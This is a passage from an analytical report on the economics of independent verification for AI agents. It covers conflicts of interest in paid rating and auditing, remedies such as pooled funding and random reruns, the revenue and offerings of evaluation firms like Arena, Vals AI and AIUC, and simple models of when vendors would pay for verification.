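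In Gujarat, a regulator could penalise a factory for a bad reading, which gave the factory a reason to pollute less once the readings were accurate. No regulator penalises a vendor because its agent scores 60%, so a similar effect on vendors would have to come from buyers.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival, Moody's, had already made the same change. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this difference in timing to estimate the effect. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s:

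$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{after}}) - (S_{\text{before}} - M_{\text{before}})$$

where $S$ and $M$ are the average ratings from S&P and Moody's, before and after S&P's change. Subtracting Moody's ratings removes anything that affected both agencies equally, such as a recession.

When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase occurred only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. A general change in S&P's standards would be hard-pressed to explain this pattern. The study does not show that the higher ratings were wrong, because S&P may have been too strict before.

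In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser calls the credit rating system, in which issuers pay for their own ratings, the closest precedent for AIUC, and notes that it contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is reasonable because AIUC-1 sets no numerical pass marks, which leaves room for judgement about how many failures are acceptable. A benchmark with a fixed scoring rule leaves less room for judgement, although the tester still chooses the harness, the time limits and which faulty runs to repeat.

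The same method could reveal a biased agent tester. Suppose a tester funded by vendor A gives A's agent 82% and vendor B's 75%, while a tester with no ties to either vendor gives them 78% and 74%. The funded tester's score is four points higher for A's agent but only one point higher for B's, so it appears to favour A by three points. If each of the four scores has a standard error of one point, the standard error of that three-point difference is two points, and chance could easily explain it. Averaging four separate comparisons of this kind would reduce the standard error to one point, enough to detect a three-point bias. Both testers would have to use the same harness.

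### The weak point in SOC 2

Outsiders can't easily spot a careless SOC 2 audit because companies usually share the reports only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

In March 2026, TechCrunch reported that an anonymous Substack writer had accused Delve, a compliance software startup, of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they met security and privacy rules. The writer claimed that audit firms had approved reports without examining them properly. Delve denied misleading anyone and said that independent, licensed auditors issued the final reports. These are allegations and not findings by a court or regulator, but they describe the kind of failure one would expect when audit firms compete on speed and price.

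Peer review, the accounting profession's main safeguard, is much older than this case. Accounting firms that do such work must have another firm inspect a sample of it every three years. If the firm reports on service organisations, as in a SOC 2 report, the sample must include some of that work. But firms choose and pay their own reviewers, so peer review has a milder form of the same conflict. A single report every three years is also a small sample for a firm that issues hundreds.

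### Which remedies would help?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the most common. It would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath, because the mathematicians could have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make different assessors' terms easier to compare. But a reader who learns that a vendor supplied $400,000 in credits still cannot calculate how much to adjust the findings.

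Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect may be smaller among professional testers, who have reputations to protect, unlike participants in a short experiment.

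Recusal works against personal conflicts, such as an employee owning shares in one lab. It cannot help when the whole organisation depends on that lab's donations or cooperation, because any colleague who took over would have the same conflict.

Accreditation shows that a verifier has the necessary skills and procedures, but Gujarat's auditors needed official recognition and still reported false readings. Accreditation is more useful if the accreditor inspects finished work and removes firms that do it badly.

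Pooled funding would break the link between a particular vendor and its verifier. Vendors could pay into a common fund, and an independent board could hire the testers. METR's donations provide a similar separation without a levy. The leading vendors could still press for more lenient methods as a group, so the board would need to include buyers and outside researchers. Even a well-funded verifier may still need the vendor's permission to see anything, as the Hugging Face inquiry shows.

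Verifiers don't need a vendor's permission to test an agent whose model anyone can download. In METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the 2025 evaluations listed as having no company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights, so METR needed no permission. For a closed agent, a contract could approximate this independence by giving verifiers a permanent right to test any version on sale, at the normal price, and to publish the scores without approval.

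Assigning verifiers at random would stop vendors from choosing a lenient one. It would work better for certification, where several firms offer the same audit, than for specialised benchmarks that only one group knows how to run. It would also require somebody with authority over both vendors and verifiers. AIUC could already do it for AIUC-1 by choosing the audit firm itself, though vendors might object to losing the choice.

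Second checks are probably the most practical remedy for distorted benchmark scores. If an independent body reran a random 20% of a verifier's tests, a verifier that had falsified ten results would have about an 11% chance of avoiding a rerun of any of them. Catching small distortions takes more reruns. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, two honest runs can differ by more than six points, so one rerun could not expose a verifier that regularly added three. Over 30 reruns, the standard error of the average difference would be only about 0.6 points, and a consistent three-point bias would be clear. For figures from live use, a second accountant could recount a random sample of the logs.

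## What does verification cost, and is anyone buying it?

AI developers and their customers spend a lot on evaluation, but most of that money buys help improving models, data about models, or checks on safeguards. Very little of it visibly pays an outsider to confirm a published claim about an agent. Cost alone doesn't explain this, since a full Terminal-Bench run costs about $2,000 at most for the leading agents.

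A market for such checks would need a defined service, a price, and customers who pay for the work rather than just donate to the tester. It would probably also have several competing suppliers, and customers who buy another check when the agent changes.

### What the evaluation companies sell

The British standards body BSI offers the closest thing to a defined service, verifying claims about an AI system's performance, bias and robustness. BSI doesn't advertise a price or describe the service as being for agents. Accounting firms mostly sell other services. PwC UK (2025) launched formal assurance over clients' AI controls, which it keeps separate from its advisory work, where it tests AI tools.

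The largest revenue figure is for Arena, the voting leaderboard formerly called LMArena. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Arena extrapolated this figure from a recent period to a full year, so it had not yet received $100 million. Customers pay for what they use, so the figure could fall quickly if they tested less.

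Arena's customers are mainly buying product research. They get detailed analysis of how the site's users rate their models. When LMArena raised money in January, it said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training. Vendors quote Arena's public rankings in launch announcements, but those rankings are separate from the paid service.

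Vals AI is closer to a verifier because it runs benchmarks on private test sets. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced that the company's revenue had grown to eight times its 2025 total and that its customer base had doubled. If both comparisons cover the same period, the average customer now spends about four times as much. Krishnan gives no dollar figure, and a small company can grow that much from a few large deals.

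Vals AI negotiates each contract and has no public price list, according to Sacra, which analyses private companies. Customers pay to run private evaluations, while the public benchmarks mainly build trust in the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have cited Vals AI's results in their model cards, so they evidently value an outside score, but the citations don't show whether they paid for it.

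| Company | What it sells | Investment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Analysis of users' votes on models | $250 million in total | $100 million annualised, June 2026 |
| Vals AI | Private evaluations and software for running them | $40 million round, August 2026 | Eight times 2025's, amount not public |
| AIUC | AIUC-1 certification and insurance | $15 million in July 2025, $40 million reported in September 2026 | Not public |
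| Artificial Analysis | Data, advice and custom benchmarks | Seed round, amount not public | Not public |
| Design Arena | Private evaluations and data on users' preferences | $7.9 million seed round, August 2026 | Not public |

AIUC first raised $15m in a seed round (Gallin, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*). *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) gives a later figure of $40m but doesn't make clear whether it is a new round or a total. These sums reflect investors' expectations, and some investors have backed more than one company in the field. Andreessen Horowitz backed both Arena and Vals AI. Nat Friedman's fund led AIUC's seed round, and AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation* lists Friedman among the investors in Artificial Analysis.

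Design Arena has about ten employees. Sacra reports that leading AI developers pay it for launch-day benchmarking and private evaluations. Paying an outsider to measure a model at launch is close to buying verification, but Design Arena measures users' preferences, not whether an agent finishes its work.

*Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription to Artificial Analysis' data at $417 a month per seat with yearly billing, or about $5,000 a year. Subscribers can export the firm's measurements and build charts from them, but a vendor or buyer who wants a particular agent tested would need the custom benchmarking that the firm offers to larger organisations.

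### Certificates and the firms that issue them

At least seven companies hold AIUC-1 certificates: UiPath, KPMG, Intercom, Cursor, Fieldguide, the voice company ElevenLabs, and BlackLine, which makes accounting software. Many of them announced that they were the first in their category to be certified. BlackLine, for example, called itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform", according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Companies can still find categories in which no one else is certified, which suggests that certificates remain rare.

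The number of suppliers has grown almost as fast as the number of known customers. Sensiba joined Schellman as a fully accredited AIUC-1 auditor in November (Sensiba, 2026). It also names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as part of the "auditor ecosystem", but doesn't say whether they have finished accreditation. BSI and LRQA, another assurance company that has partnered with AIUC, bring the total to eight firms. They compete only for the audit, not for AIUC's technical tests.

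It is too early to count renewals. UiPath received its certificate in March 2026, so its next yearly audit falls in 2027. A renewal would be better evidence than a first purchase, because the company would know by then whether the certificate had helped it win customers.

Because AIUC-1 tests safeguards, none of these certificates counts as a purchase of performance verification.

### The British survey

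*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the most detailed count of assurance firms. It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and together contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added, roughly the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it.

These numbers cover far more than outside checks. Only 84 of the 524 firms were specialist assurance companies, and they contributed £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did the work in-house. DSIT counted consulting, advice and training alongside technical tools for assessing AI, so the total includes work that verifies nothing, such as writing a client's AI policy. DSIT has no separate figure for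 testing agents.

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) states that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market and that the quality of what the market supplies is unclear. It also gives a count of 161 UK-based assurance firms, which it attributes to the 2024 analysis. The trade association techUK was still using the 2024 figure in June 2026.

In 2024 DSIT thought the AI assurance market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later it forecast £18.8 billion, on the condition that barriers to AI adoption were addressed, although its data had changed far less than its forecast. Neither number is evidence of sales. The government has more recent figures for a related market, AI security, in which firms protect AI systems from attack. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* reports that the number of providers grew from 66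 to 111 in about a year.

### What each kind of check costs

The table compares the known costs. The certification fee comes from *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification*, a guide by Vanta, a compliance software company. The trial cost is illustrative and assumes ten minutes of staff time per case at $40 an hour.

| Method | Approximate cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| One full Terminal-Bench 2.1 run of a leading agent | $134–$2,059 | The submitter, often the vendor |
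| Buyer's trial on 200 of its own cases | $1,300 in staff time, plus the agent's fees | The buyer |
| First ISO/IEC 42001 certification (governance only) | $7,000–$20,000 | The company certified |
| AIUC-1 certification (safeguards only) | Not public | The vendor |
| One ARC-AGI-3 run | $10,000 under ARC Prize's limit, but up to $49,800 for GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize, from donations and credits |
| The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 trials | $40,000 | The researchers |
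| METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI | $400,000 in model credits, plus staff time | OpenAI gave the credits, METR paid its own staff |

The benchmark costs are mostly for computing and leave out pay for the people who build the harness and read the trajectories. Certification fees mainly cover labor. Vanta explains that certifiers set their price by the number of audit days, the assessors' rates, travel and overheads. A verifier who reran an agent, read its trajectories and wrote a report that others could rely on would have both kinds of cost, so the price would probably be well above $2,000.

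Even so, a $20,000 fee would be small for most sizeable vendors, and they would pay it if they expected the result to bring in more than that.

### Why a vendor would pay

The vendors that buy certificates today get help with sales, and sometimes insurance. Fin says a certified company receives, among other things, a badge for its website and sales material. ElevenLabs obtained an insurance policy for its voice agents based on its AIUC-1 certification, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek certification would be that buyers ask for it.

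Verified performance could also let a good vendor charge more. Suppose two vendors both claim that their agents resolve 80% of enquiries, but one agent resolves 80% and the other only 50%. Each buyer has 10,000 enquiries a year and saves $5 whenever an agent resolves one, so the better agent is worth $40,000 a year and the weaker one $25,000. Buyers know that one vendor is exaggerating but not which, so they will pay either vendor no more than the average, $32,500.

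The better vendor loses $7,500 per customer because nobody can tell it apart, and the weaker vendor gains the same amount. Now a verifier offers a perfectly accurate test for a yearly fee $F$. The better vendor, with $n$ customers, should buy it if

$$F < n\,(\$40{,}000 - P)$$

where $P$ is the price it could charge without verification. That price depends on how buyers interpret a missing test result.

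| What buyers assume about an unverified vendor | Price it can charge | Better vendor's gain per customer | Highest fee worth paying with 10 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is equally likely to be either | $32,500 | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| It is the weaker one | $25,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |

If the test costs $20,000, the better vendor needs only three customers to profit from buying it, even if buyers don't think less of a vendor that has no result. A startup with one or two customers would not buy the test, although it may have the better agent.

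When verification costs between $75,000 and $150,000, whether the better vendor pays for it depends on what buyers expect. If buyers are used to unverified claims, the better vendor doesn't pay, and buyers never learn to expect a test. The better vendor does pay if buyers already distrust unverified vendors, which then justifies that distrust. Either situation can last. A market for verification might therefore fail to start even though it could survive once established, and a few large buyers could get it started by insisting on test results.

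### When the test is noisy or too easy to pass

A real test will sometimes fail a good agent or certify a bad one. Suppose the verifier tests each agent once on ten enquiries and certifies any that resolves at least seven. The 80% agent passes 88% of the time and the 50% agent 17%. If only the better vendor takes the test, buyers will pay about $26,600 for an agent without a certificate, because it might be a good one that failed by chance.

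The better vendor's expected gain is then

$$0.88 \times (\$40{,}000 - \$26{,}600) \approx \$11{,}800$$

per customer, down from $15,000 with a perfect test. The weaker vendor could expect to gain about $2,300 per customer by taking its chances. With ten customers it would gamble on any fee below $23,000, and with a hundred customers on any fee below $230,000. A cheap, noisy test therefore attracts exactly the vendors it is meant to expose, especially large ones. If vendors can retake the test and keep failures secret, the 50% agent has a 61% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

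Using more enquiries solves this problem cheaply. With 200 enquiries and a pass mark of 150, the better agent passes 97% of the time and the weaker one almost never does. More enquiries would not help if the test were unsound, for example because one vendor had tuned its agent to the questions.

Vendors may pay even for a certificate that anyone can get. If both agents are certain to pass, buyers learn nothing from a certificate and will still pay $32,500 for either agent. But if buyers assume that a vendor without a certificate has something to hide, that vendor can charge only $25,000. Each vendor would then pay up to $7,500 per customer for a certificate to avoid looking worse than the other. The certifier would have plenty of customers, who might even renew every year, without helping buyers choose the better agent.

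Strong sales of certificates are therefore poor evidence that certification works. This concern applies to AI agents because vendors choose their own AIUC-1 auditors, who compete for repeat business. Buyers may also not examine certificates closely. In focus groups for DSIT's 2024 report, members of the public judged technology by shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks. Corporate buyers are presumably more careful, but they too can treat certification as a formality.

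The example leaves out outcome pricing and warranties. Both cost a vendor less if its agent succeeds 80% of the time rather than 50%, so the vendor with the better agent can also offer them as evidence of its agent's performance.

### Why there may be too little verification

A published test result helps every buyer, including those who paid nothing for it. In the example, a buyer who learned which agent was better could get $40,000 of value for $32,500, a gain of $7,500. No single buyer would pay $20,000 for a test that gained it $7,500. Ten buyers would gain $75,000 in total, at least until the vendor raised its price, but each would prefer that another buyer pay for the test.

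Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, which analysed the British market for the government, lists this problem, positive externalities, as one of four barriers to growth, along with information asymmetries, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure. It concludes from interviews and economic theory that supply lags behind possible demand, and it covers AI assurance in general. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, similarly found limits on both supply and demand.

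Testers can fund their work by selling private evaluations, as Vals AI and Design Arena do, with results that only the customer sees. But other buyers learn nothing from a private report, and a vendor who dislikes the result can choose not to mention it. Public scores then depend on donations or on testers who publish them as advertising.

The second reason for undersupply is that agents change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and was selling version 5.2 by November. A vendor that builds on such a model may have a substantially different agent every few months. If a $20,000 report stayed valid for a year, the better vendor with ten customers would gain $55,000 after paying for it. If buyers wanted a new report every quarter, four reports would cost $80,000, and the vendor would lose $5,000 by having its agent verified.

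Slow procedures make this worse. DSIT's roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms opted out because of the cost. An AI agent might be obsolete by the time it was certified. Benchmark testing can be much faster. Andreessen Horowitz says Vals AI can produce results within hours of getting access to a model. The investor has an interest in praising the company, but a few hours is plausible for an automated test.

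Vendors may also refuse to give verifiers the information they need. DSIT reports that assurance firms see a lack of information about AI systems as a barrier, and that clients withhold it partly because they worry about commercial secrets. A vendor with a weak agent has another reason to refuse, because in the example it earns $7,500 more per customer when nobody checks.

The shortage mostly affects agents from smaller companies and figures from live use, such as resolution rates, because few people outside a vendor's own customers would read a report on those. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and others test the best-known models without charging the vendors, because those scores attract readers, donors or customers.
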